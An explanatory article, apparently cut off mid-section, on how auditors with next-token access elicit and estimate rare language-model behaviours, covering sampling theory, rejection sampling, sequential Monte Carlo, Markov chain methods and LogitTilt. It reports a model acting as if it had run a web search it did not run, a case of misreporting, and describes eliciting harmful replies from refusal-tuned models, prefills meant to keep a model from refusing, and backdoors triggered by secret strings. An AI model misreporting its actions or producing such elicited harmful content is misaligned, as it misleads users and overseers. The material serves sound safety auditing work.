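# Eliciting rare behaviours from a language model with only next-token access

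## Next-token access and the problem of rare behaviours

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT write replies by repeatedly drawing fragments according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a different reply each time, and an unwanted kind of reply may appear only once in ten thousand replies. Developers test a model before release, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. An auditor who wants to see the rare replies before users do can keep sampling until they appear by chance, or can change how the fragments are drawn. Changing the draw requires only the probabilities, without training the model or seeing its internals.

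### How a model produces a reply

The fragments are tokens: short words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often 100,000 or more. Generation starts from a context, which holds the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever part of the reply already exists. From the context the model computes one number per token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. With zᵢ for the logit of token i and τ for a setting called the temperature,

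probability of token i = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

A sampler picks one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the sampler picks a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit.

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the many variants of this loop. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. As the temperature falls towards 0, the sampler approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives the same reply every time. Temperature has a large effect on rare events. Suppose three candidate tokens have logits 4, 2 and −4. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.03%. Halving the temperature lowers the third token's probability to about 1 in 9 million. Doubling it raises that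 probability to 1.3%, but also raises the probability of every other unlikely token, sensible or not. Top-k and nucleus sampling exclude the least likely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. A failure rate therefore depends on the sampler settings and the context as well as the model, so two auditors who use different temperatures are measuring different things.

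### What next-token access allows

An auditor has next-token access to a target model (the model under audit) when the auditor can submit any text and read the probability the model gives to each possible next token. The auditor cannot see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the activations (the intermediate values of the computation) or the gradients (which measure how the output would respond to small changes). Skapars and Manino (2026) kept to this restriction in *BLOOM-WILT*, although the four models they audited had public weights. Some related methods need more access. For example, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a model's internal representations to decide which half-written replies should get more of the samples.

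An auditor with next-token access can do two things that an ordinary user, who sees only finished text, cannot. First, the auditor can score any reply, including one written by a person, by feeding it in token by token and calculating the exact probability the target model assigns to it. Second, the auditor can control the sampling by reading the probabilities at each step, altering them by any rule, drawing a token from the altered distribution and adding it to the context for the next step.

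### Behaviours as events over whole replies

Scoring works because the probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities. For a context x and a reply y made of tokens y₁ to yₖ,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁).

These products are tiny even for dull replies. If each token of a 200-token answer has probability 0.8, the answer as a whole has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. A low probability for one exact wording is therefore no sign of a rare behaviour. A behaviour is a property that a great many different replies share, and its probability is the sum over all of them:

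P(behaviour | x) = Σ p(y | x) × J(x, y),

where J is 1 if a judge finds the behaviour in the reply and 0 if not. The judge may be a search for a word, or another language model with written criteria. Many judges give a graded score, and the auditor then sets a threshold above which a reply counts. A behaviour is rare when this sum is small but above zero under the target model's ordinary sampling. Nobody can compute the sum directly, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 200 tokens.

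Some auditors want an example of the behaviour, which is a rollout (one complete sampled reply or conversation) that shows the behaviour and that the target model could plausibly have produced unaided. Skapars and Manino argue that developers get more use from an example than from a rate, because they can inspect it for the cause, train the model against it or use it to strengthen a monitor.

Whether to release a model may depend on how often a behaviour occurs. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out a version of the problem of estimating that rate. Given a model, a distribution of inputs and a yes-or-no property of outputs, the task is to estimate the property's probability efficiently, even when it is too small for naive sampling to detect. An auditor who has pushed the model towards a behaviour and then seen it knows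 that the behaviour is possible, but not whether it happens once in a thousand replies or once in a billion.

Discovering a behaviour that nobody has named is the hardest aim, because no judge exists to look for it. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack. One such behaviour, "calculator hacking", appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed real ChatGPT conversations with newer models writing the next reply, and concluded in retrospect that an automated audit of such replies would have caught the behaviour before release.

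OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Some months later the company traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent per response with that setting as without it. A reward signal used to train the personality had favoured metaphors with creatures, and the habit spread to responses where the setting was off. The problem had not lowered any test score, and a tester who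 saw one goblin in one answer would have had no reason to object, because only the frequency was odd. Skapars and Manino have since used "goblin fixation" as a benign control among the behaviours they try to elicit.

### Why plain sampling fails

Suppose a behaviour has probability p in some context and the auditor draws N independent rollouts. The chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

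If a behaviour occurs with probability p = 1 in 10,000 per rollout, a test of 100 rollouts has about a 1% chance of producing it, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 rollouts. A service that receives a million similar queries a day would produce the behaviour about 100 times a day on average. After N rollouts without the behaviour, the 95% upper limit on p is roughly 3/N, so 100 such rollouts rule out only rates above about 3%.

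One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for a rare behaviour. In ChatGPT traffic for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured 13.7 cases of disallowed violent content per 100,000 assistant turns, 11.4 of help with non-violent wrongdoing and 3.7 of disallowed self-harm content. Even a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day in ChatGPT, which OpenAI (2025) said handles more than 2.5 billion messages daily.

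Estimating a rate takes more samples than finding an example, because a single hit leaves the rate almost undetermined. The relative error of a plain estimate is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of hits. An auditor who wants to estimate a 1-in-10,000 rate to within 10% needs about 100 hits, which means a million rollouts for one context. Liu and colleagues estimate that an event near 1 in 100,000 requires about a million samples, but that many would yield only about ten hits and an error of around a third.

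Sample size also limits which new types of misbehaviour an audit can discover. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Even on that generous assumption, a sample of about 700,000 items reliably exposes only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a limit of 1 in 200,000 messages for measuring how often behaviours occur.

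In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested what repeated sampling uncovers. They gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to five models whose developers had tuned them to refuse such requests. The requests were plainly worded and used no tricks to get round safety training. For each request, each model gave one greedy reply, then 10,000 replies at temperature 1. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

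| Target model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the greedy test, four of the five models show almost no failures, and Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe. With modest numbers of samples, the Llama model fails on fewer requests than the Qwen model. After about 1,000 samples per request, the Llama model fails on more, so which of the two counts as safer depends on how many samples the tester draws.

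The right-hand column needs careful reading because the judge has 10,000 chances to be wrong on each request. By the formula above, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce at least one false hit on 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The error rate is probably lower than that, at least on Olmo-3-7B's replies, since the same judge flagged none of the 10,000 replies on 82% of requests to that model. The models tested are also small and answer single questions without a separate reasoning stage, so the percentages do not transfer to the largest current systems. Running the experiment on those systems would also take more compute. It required more than 15 million replies, and for a request with no flagged replies it can only place the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000.

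### Searching the input and changing the output

The repeated-sampling experiment drew many replies to each request to see how they varied. Most safety testing instead uses many prompts and draws only one or a few replies to each. Some methods that vary the prompt search for strings of tokens that trigger a behaviour, while others have a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. Replaying real traffic also varies the prompt, but is less adversarial.

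A low average failure rate can hide either kind of rarity. For example, 1,000 queries that each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of a bad reply have the same average rate as 1,000 queries of which one fails a tenth of the time and the rest never fail. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad reply to query i its elicitation probability, pᵢ, and write the risk of at least one failure across n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With one reply per query, this risk is about 10% for both sets, so a single pass can hardly tell them apart. In the second set, the auditor has to find the one bad query, after which 30 rollouts will almost surely produce a bad reply. The first set has no such query, because its failures are unlikely replies to ordinary queries.

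In real models, the probability of a rare behaviour depends on both the input and how the output is sampled. When Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful reply could shift by several orders of magnitude. A thorough audit therefore has to cover a range of inputs as well as the possible outputs for each.

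In decoding-time elicitation, the auditor leaves the context unchanged and samples from an altered distribution, the proposal, in which the behaviour is more probable than under the target model. (Angell and colleagues also do this, and reweight the samples to recover a rate, but they build their proposal by editing activations.) The proposal should raise the probability of the behaviour but otherwise stay as close to the target model as possible. Someone auditing for goblins could add a large constant to the logit of "goblin" at every step and get goblins in every reply, but most would appear in sentences that the target model would almost never produce. With next-token access, the auditor can detect this by scoring each reply under the unmodified model.

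## The ideal sampler and what it costs to approach it

The best possible proposal makes the rare behaviour certain and changes nothing else. It keeps only the replies that show the behaviour and scales up the target model's probabilities for them until they again add to 1. With B for the event that the judge finds the behaviour,

p(y | x, B) = p(y | x) × J(x, y) / P(B | x).

The ideal sampler preserves the relative probabilities of replies that show B, so if the model writes one such reply three times as often as another, the sampler does too. An auditor could sample from the same distribution by running the model for long enough and keeping only the replies that show B. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of drawing such samples efficiently "behavior posterior sampling". Angell and colleagues point out that the same distribution would give the most precise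 estimate of a failure rate, but that sampling from it is generally intractable.

### The look-ahead factor

A model writes one token at a time, so a sampler needs the ideal distribution in the form of next-token probabilities. Bayes' rule supplies them. Let h stand for the context plus the reply so far, and v for a candidate next token. Then

p(v | h, B) = p(v | h) × P(B | h, v) / P(B | h).

The fraction on the right is the look-ahead factor. Its numerator is the chance that the finished reply will show B if v comes next and the unmodified model writes the rest. Its denominator is the same chance before v is chosen. Tokens that make the behaviour more likely have a factor above 1, and those that make it less likely have a factor below 1. The new probabilities add to 1 because P(B | h) is the average of P(B | h, v) over all possible next tokens, weighted by the unmodified model's probabilities.

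If we multiply these probabilities along a whole reply, each numerator cancels the next denominator. The product is the model's probability for the reply, times J(x, y), divided by P(B | x), which is the formula for the ideal distribution. With exact factors, every rollout would therefore be a faithful example of the behaviour, however rare the behaviour was. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) derive the same result for any scoring rule that applies to finished text in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

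Suppose the behaviour is an uncalled-for mention of goblins, and that 99% of replies to some question begin with "The" and the other 1% with "Imagine". If goblins appear in 0.01% of the replies that begin with "The" and 9% of those that begin with "Imagine", the total probability of a goblin is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09, or about 1 in 1,000.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a goblin afterwards | Look-ahead factor | Probability given a goblin |
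|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.9% |
| "Imagine" | 1% | 0.09 | 90 | 90.1% |

The model hardly ever begins with "Imagine", yet nine out of ten goblin replies do.

The auditor cannot read P(B | h, v) off the model or calculate it exactly, because it depends on every possible ending. Estimating it from rollouts takes as many as estimating any other equally rare event. After "The", an error of 10% requires about a million rollouts, and the sampler needs such an estimate for every plausible token at every position. Those million rollouts would already contain about 100 goblin replies, which are what the auditor wanted. Later in a reply, the estimate can require far fewer rollouts. For example, once the reply has begun with "Imagine", about one rollout in 11 contains a goblin. In this example, though, the first token matters most, and its factor takes the most rollouts to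 measure.

Practical methods therefore approximate the factor or do without it. The approximation can come from a small trained network or, in LogitTilt, from the target model's own probabilities when it is instructed to show the behaviour. Methods without a factor rely on the judge's verdict on finished replies.

### What goes wrong when the constraint acts late

A sampler can produce the behaviour every time and still misrepresent how the model fails. Suppose it samples the first token from the model as usual, then forces a goblin into the last sentence. 99% of its samples begin with "The", but only 9.9% of the goblin replies the model produces on its own do. A developer who used those samples to train the model to avoid goblins in replies that begin with "The" would leave about 90% of the failures in place.

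Research on grammar-constrained decoding has documented this distortion. Programs that need valid code or database queries from a language model often mask tokens, setting the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero at each step and renormalising the rest. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy model that writes five binary digits at random. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. The model gives all strings the same probability, so each valid one should appear with probability 1/17. But masking allows either digit at the first step, so half of all outputs start with 0, after which only zeros are allowed. The string 00000 therefore gets probability 1/2, and each of the other valid strings gets 1/32.

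*AdapTrack* (2025) states that any two valid outputs should keep the ratio of probabilities that the model gives them. Masking violates this condition. In the toy case, the ratio should be 1, but masking makes it 16. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that constrained generation commits to a beginning even when most of its likely continuations are errors, which raises the probability of outputs that are improbable under the model.

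Masking would work less well for behaviours than it does for grammars. A mask removes a token only when no valid completion could follow it. Nearly any unfinished English text could still mention a goblin, so the mask would remove nothing until the text was close to the length limit, and would then force the word in.

For grammars, correcting masking takes little extra computation. Özgü and colleagues show that the missing multiplier for each token is the probability that the model will go on to satisfy the grammar, which is the look-ahead factor up to a constant. They trained a small network to predict this probability from the state of the software that tracks the grammar, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid. Averaged across grammars, the corrected sampler's KL divergence from the ideal distribution was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's,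 and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. The same method would fail for a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because 1,000 ordinary outputs would usually contain no example of it.

### The minimum distance from the model

Even the ideal sampler differs from the model, and its KL divergence from the model has a simple formula. For a sampler q and the model p, the divergence is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)],

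with the sum over all replies. It is the average, over replies that q produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply is under q than under p.

Now suppose that q always shows B. On every reply that q can produce, the model's probability p(y) equals P(B) times the ideal sampler's probability p(y | B). Substituting this into the sum gives

KL(q ‖ p) = −ln P(B) + KL(q ‖ p(· | B)).

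A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Any sampler that always shows B therefore has a divergence of at least −ln P(B) nats from the model, and only the ideal sampler reaches that minimum. In the goblin example the minimum is 6.9 nats. It rises by 2.3 nats each time the behaviour becomes ten times rarer, so it is 9.2 nats at 1 in 10,000 and 13.8 at 1 in a million. The proof doesn't depend on how q works, so the bound holds whether q comes from an altered prompt, a fine-tuned model or a change to the sampling rule.

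The last term of the equation measures avoidable distortion. The sampler that forces a goblin at the end is 9.1 nats from the model. Of these, 6.9 are unavoidable for any sampler that always shows a goblin, and the other 2.2 come from starting too many replies with "The".

An auditor who accepts some misses can use a sampler much closer to the model. A sampler that shows the goblin in half of its replies can be as little as 2.8 nats from the model, and one that shows it in a tenth can be as little as 0.4 nats away. A 10% hit rate is already 100 times the natural rate in this example, so an auditor gains little by requiring the goblin in every reply.

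The same identity lets an auditor compare samplers without knowing P(B). For each hit from a candidate sampler, the auditor computes the log of the model's probability for that reply minus the log of the sampler's. The average of these differences, plus the log of the hit rate, estimates ln P(B) minus the distance between the candidate's hits and the ideal distribution. Since ln P(B) is the same for every candidate, the highest score marks the most faithful one. Xun and colleagues ranked system prompts this way from 16 replies each, adjusting the averages so that a prompt with few hits could not win by luck. This ranking produced better samplers than choosing the prompt with the highest hit rate. (The same probability ratios, used as weights, turn biased samples into an estimate of the failure rate.)

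### What reweighting cannot reach

Every factor multiplies a probability that the model already assigns, so a probability of zero stays zero. In theory, the softmax never gives an exact zero, but top-k and nucleus sampling assign zero to the tokens they exclude, so a behaviour that depends on one of those tokens is impossible under those settings.

Very small probabilities matter more in practice. Someone may have trained a model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret string. Without the string, the behaviour might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ or less. The ideal distribution still exists, at least 46 nats from the model's own, but its samples would be outputs the model would not produce in the lifetime of any service. The process that leads to the behaviour in those samples might also differ from the one the string triggers.

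The auditor then has to search over inputs. Xun and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies if another model plays the user and the auditor treats that model's prompt and the target model's reply as one text. The ideal samples would then show which prompts lead to the behaviour. This helps with triggers that a simulated user might plausibly type, but not with a password of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which random guessing would produce about once in 10²⁵ attempts.

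### Judging finished replies: rejection sampling and best-of-N

Rejection sampling draws complete replies from the unmodified model and discards those that the judge does not flag. The remaining replies are exact samples from the ideal distribution, apart from the judge's mistakes. The auditor needs only finished text and trains nothing. The method is impractical for rare behaviours because each hit takes, on average, 1/P(B) rollouts and as many judge calls. That means 1,000 of each in the goblin example and 100,000 of each for a 1-in-100,000 behaviour.

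Xun and colleagues drew 50 million replies to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, to get true samples against which to test methods that use less compute. The replies came from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and were limited to 50 tokens each. They identified behaviours by matching text patterns, so labelling took almost no compute. One pattern, the word "goblin", appeared in about 1 in 9,000 replies to a request for a review of *The Old Man and the Sea*. Even with 50 million replies per prompt, 32 of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour had fewer than 500 hits.

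Best-of-N draws N replies and returns the one with the highest judge score. It takes N rollouts and N judge calls, and always returns a reply. With a yes-or-no judge and ties broken at random, any hit it returns is as faithful as one from rejection sampling. With a graded judge, it favours the most extreme replies, including those the judge scored highly by mistake. Drawing more replies creates more chances for one of these mistakenly scored replies to be returned.

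Best-of-N also cannot move far from the model. A reply must appear in at least one of the N draws to be returned, so the probability of returning it is at most N times its probability under the model. The KL divergence from the model is therefore at most ln N. Given the minimum distance above, best-of-N cannot show the behaviour nearly every time unless N is at least about 1/P(B). A better judge does not change this, because it only chooses among replies the model has already written.

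The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues amounts to best-of-N with N = 10,000. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that independent sampling on this scale takes too much computation for developers who test many checkpoints during training. It proposes directing the computation to candidates that are likely to depart from a refusal and that differ in meaning from one another.

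### Pruning half-written replies: beam search

Rejection sampling uses as much computation on a reply whose opening made the behaviour very unlikely as on one that nearly showed it. Methods that inspect unfinished replies are meant to reduce this wasted computation.

Beam search is the oldest of these methods. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step, extends them, and outputs the most probable result. It tends to produce repetitive text and suits translation better than open-ended dialogue. An auditor can replace the probability ranking with a judge's score. This version needs no training. With ten partial replies, five extensions of each, and 20 rounds of ten tokens, it takes 1,000 judge calls and generates as much text as 50 full replies of 200 tokens.

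Judge-guided beam search has two weaknesses. First, it always keeps the top scorers, so its output is not a sample from any known distribution, and the surviving replies often share a single early choice. Zhao and colleagues note that even with perfect look-ahead information, always taking the best-scoring token does not produce samples from the ideal distribution. Second, a judge of finished text scores a partial reply only on what it already contains. A reply that so far consists only of "Imagine" contains no goblin, so it gets the same score as one that consists only of "The".

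Liu and colleagues measured how badly a score on unfinished text can mislead a search. Their method, a weighted ensemble, resamples partial replies at random instead of keeping only the best. It pauses at checkpoints, groups the partial replies, and gives every group about the same number of continuations, so promising but rare beginnings are continued more often. Each partial reply has a weight that keeps the final estimate correct on average, even if the grouping is poor. They tested the method by estimating how often a small story-writing model turns toxic after a given opening, which has a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

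Grouping partial stories by the judge's score alone produced finished stories that were toxic 97% of the time, but it was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping early text by the model's internal representations and switching to the judge's score later lowered the hit rate to 77%, but was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. A high hit rate is therefore poor evidence that the hits represent the model's failures well. The more efficient method also requires the model's internal representations, which next-token access doesn't provide.

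### Sequential Monte Carlo with learned look-ahead

Sequential Monte Carlo also works on a set of partial replies, but it copies and discards them at random in proportion to explicit weights. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, called twisted sequential Monte Carlo, a "twist function" ψ gives each partial reply a number that estimates its prospects. One step goes as follows:

1. Extend each partial reply by one token, drawn from the model or from some other proposal.
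2. Give it the weight ψ(new text) / ψ(old text), multiplied by the model's probability for the token divided by the proposal's.
3. Draw a new set of partial replies from the current one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights.

At the last token, the judge's verdict replaces ψ. The best possible ψ is proportional to P(B | text so far). With this ψ, the weight in step 2 equals the look-ahead factor when the model itself proposes the tokens.

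In the goblin example, suppose the auditor starts 1,000 replies. After one token, about 990 begin with "The" and 10 with "Imagine". Resampling with exact factors of 0.1 and 90 leaves about 99 that begin with "The" and 901 that begin with "Imagine". If the unmodified model then finished all 1,000, about 81 would mention a goblin, compared with one without resampling. The 901 "Imagine" replies are identical at first and differ only once the model continues them.

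An auditor can also build ψ into the proposal by multiplying each next-token probability by ψ and renormalising. This makes tokens with high ψ more likely from the start, so the auditor needs to discard fewer replies afterwards. Running K replies in parallel takes about as much compute as K ordinary rollouts, plus an evaluation of ψ at every token.

ψ is hard to obtain. Zhao and colleagues train it as a neural network. Training raises the network's output on the beginnings of replies that show the behaviour and lowers it on beginnings that the current ψ overweights. The target model's weights stay fixed, but the method is still hard to reconcile with any requirement to audit without training, because the auditor has to train a network for each behaviour. That training requires examples of the behaviour, which are scarce.

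The method worked well in the original tests. Zhao and colleagues had a 33-million-parameter story model produce text that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of draws to produce one such text. With the learned ψ built into the proposal, they approximated the ideal distribution using orders of magnitude fewer parallel replies than when the model proposed the tokens. On an easier version, which replaced the 99% cut-off with the classifier's probability, the sampler was about 1.1 nats from the ideal, measured in either direction. On a fill-in task, where 15 tokens of text had to lead into a given ten-token continuation, the sampler averaged 24 nats from the ideal.

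Later comparisons on larger models or rarer behaviours were less favourable. Liu and colleagues gave twisted sequential Monte Carlo a budget of 1,024 samples on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With the look-ahead estimate guiding sampling, 1.6% of samples for requests about disinformation were hits, compared with 2.6% from the unmodified model. For requests about illegal goods, the method produced no hits, where plain sampling would have found two or three on average. Liu and colleagues were testing a rival method, but Xun and colleagues, who were comparing many methods, also found that training such an estimate did no better than fine-tuning the model on examples from rejection sampling. On the rarest behaviours, the training runs produced too few hits to learn from.

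One response is to give the helper a graded signal. Xun and colleagues describe a successor, Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, that trains first on replies with moderately high classifier scores and then on replies with higher ones, so learning can begin before any full example has appeared. They left it out of their comparison because it needs continuous scores. Many behaviours can only be scored as present or absent, such as whether a reply contains a particular word.

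### Revising one reply: Markov chain sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take a method from statistical physics that needs neither a helper nor the model's probabilities. It starts from one complete reply and revises it repeatedly. Each step cuts the current reply at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and scores the result. If the score s has risen, the new reply replaces the old one. If it has fallen, the new reply still replaces the old one with probability

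exp[β × (new score − old score)],

where β sets how strongly the sampler favours high scores. (Replies of varying length need a further correction.) After enough steps, the chain visits replies with probability proportional to p(y | x) × exp[β s(y)]. This is a tilted version of the model's distribution over whole replies, and also the distribution that reinforcement learning aims for when it penalises divergence from the original model. The model's own probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, because the model itself wrote the new ending. The auditor therefore needs only an interface that continues a reply from a given beginning.

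Dorman and colleagues tested the method on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted behaviour was unreadable text, measured by a standard index that rises with word and sentence length. Each step generated about 50 new tokens and scored one reply, and the whole run took about 400 million tokens. They raised β in stages, then combined the samples from all the stages to estimate how often the unmodified model produced each score. The chain reached scores well beyond the range in the training stories, while plain sampling with the same number of tokens barely left that range. With the chain, they could also estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could detect. In some of the extreme cases, a character's name turned into an endless run of "ru". The model gave these strange stories a high probability.

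Successive samples from a chain resemble one another, and a chain can get stuck among similar replies for a long time. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each stage, along with any stage whose parallel chains disagreed too much. Doubling the number of steps still changed some estimates for the most extreme scores by almost their full size, so those figures are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. In the goblin example, a chain can get stuck on replies that start with "The" because moving to "Imagine" requires the cut to fall before the first token. For a 200-token reply, that happens once in 200 steps if all cut points are equally likely. The model then has to sample "Imagine", which it does 1% of the time, so the move happens about once in 20,000 steps.

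With a yes-or-no judge, every reply has the same score until the first hit, so the chain accepts every change and the method is no better than plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues say that sparse behaviours need a substitute score that varies smoothly and correlates with the behaviour, but finding one may be harder than running the chain.

### How close practical samplers come

Xun and colleagues tested how closely a sampler that uses little compute can approximate the ideal one. Their benchmark has 21 tasks on Qwen3.5-0.8B, with behaviours that occur naturally in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 replies. A sampler had to produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time, using no more than two model runs per reply. They measured the KL divergence in both directions between the sampler's replies that showed the behaviour and the true samples, to detect both kinds of failure that the sampler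 missed and unrealistic failures that it produced. They also counted the model runs needed to build the sampler.

Methods that involve no training, such as choosing among thousands of machine-written system prompts, stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, still far from the ideal. Fine-tuning on true examples kept improving and caught up at about a million runs, most of them used to find the examples. None of the more elaborate training methods clearly beat it.

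On one task, the behaviour was using a particular swear word when explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", which the model does about once in 18,000 replies. After 3.7 million runs, the fine-tuned model's hits were 3 to 4 nats from the true samples. The best prompt, found with 19,000 runs, gave hits about 25 nats away. Rejection sampling would have found one true example in the same 19,000 runs. The prompt can keep producing hits with few further runs, but they differ from the true samples, which were ordinary explanations that happened to contain the word. The prompted model abandoned the question and swore at the user. By the identity above, the prompted hits are about 35 nats from the unmodified model, of which only 10 are unavoidable.

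These tests used a very small model and short replies, but the prompt-based methods also stayed far from the ideal on models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. Every method did worse on two behaviours that only a language-model judge could recognise, in replies of up to 2,048 tokens, partly because divergence accumulates with each token. Xun and colleagues also tested a change that needs little extra computation. They blended the altered next-token probabilities with the original model's for the first part of the reply, then let the original model write the rest. This lowered the divergence in both directions for every method they applied it to, which suggests that the altered samplers had been changing the model's probabilities more than the behaviour required.

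## Tilting a model towards its own prompted behaviour

A prompt that asks for a behaviour often produces it, but Xun and colleagues found that the replies may look nothing like the model's spontaneous failures. At every token, LogitTilt, the sampling method Skapars and Manino use in their audits, combines the target model's probabilities in the real conversation with its probabilities under a prompt that asks for the behaviour. It favours tokens that are likely in both. The method requires no training and doesn't use a second model to write the reply.

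### One token at a time

Let p(v) be the probability of token v in the real conversation, and q(v) its probability under the prompt. LogitTilt chooses each token as follows:

1. Run the target model on the conversation and the reply so far, and read p(v) for every token.
2. Run it again on the same text, with a system prompt (instructions at the start of the context) that asks for the behaviour, and read q(v). In this second context a short prefill opens the reply in a way that commits the model to the behaviour, so that it is less likely to refuse.
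3. Remove every token for which p(v) is below 0.0001. Skapars and Manino call this limit the naturalness floor.
4. For each remaining token, add log p(v) and β log q(v), and turn the sums into probabilities with the softmax.
5. Draw a token and append it to the reply in both contexts.

Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so each surviving token gets a probability proportional to p(v) × q(v)^β. The auditor sets the strength β, and a β of 0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged except for the effect of the floor. A language model writes the system prompt and the prefill from a description of the behaviour, and neither appears in the finished transcript.

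Suppose a user asks why bread rises, the behaviour is mentioning goblins when nothing calls for it, and the reply so far is "Yeast cells are tiny". The table gives made-up probabilities for three possible next tokens. The last column shows classifier-free guidance, an older method, for comparison.

| Next token | Unmodified model | Under the prompt | LogitTilt, β = 1 | Classifier-free guidance, γ = 1.5 |
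|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fungi" | 70% | 5% | 16% | 0.4% |
| "creatures" | 29.5% | 60% | 83% | 23% |
| "goblins" | 0.5% | 35% | 1% | 77% |

For "creatures", the product is 0.295 × 0.60 = 0.177. The products for "fungi" and "goblins" are 0.035 and 0.00175, so "creatures" gets 83% of the total. The prompt makes "fungi" unlikely, and the unmodified model would rarely write "goblins" at this point. "Creatures" is plausible in both contexts, and it makes a goblin easier to mention later. With β at 1.5, the share for "creatures" rises to 94%.

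Without the floor, the tilted distribution is the next-token distribution that maximises β times the average of log q(v), minus its KL divergence from p. A larger β therefore gives more weight to the prompted behaviour and less to staying close to the model.

LogitTilt multiplies p(v) by q(v)^β in place of the ideal sampler's look-ahead factor. This requires only one extra model run per token, but it is a rough substitute. In the earlier example, the model began 1% of its replies with "Imagine" and 99% with "The", and a goblin was 900 times as likely after "Imagine". Suppose the prompted model begins with "Imagine" 60% of the time. At β = 1, LogitTilt then begins only 1.5% of replies with "Imagine", while the ideal sampler begins 90% that way. The prompt also favours goblins at every later token, so many replies that begin with "The" may still contain one, and the hit rate can be high even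 though the mix of openings is wrong.

LogitTilt also changes the sampling when the prompt makes no difference to the next token. In that case q equals p, and the sampler draws in proportion to p(v)^(1+β), which is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/(1+β). This makes the text more predictable, but a control run showed that the added predictability accounts for little of the increase in the behaviour.

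### Guidance and fixed word lists

Classifier-free guidance came from text-to-image generation, where it makes pictures follow their captions more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to language models. In the notation above, each token's score is

log p(v) + γ [log q(v) − log p(v)],

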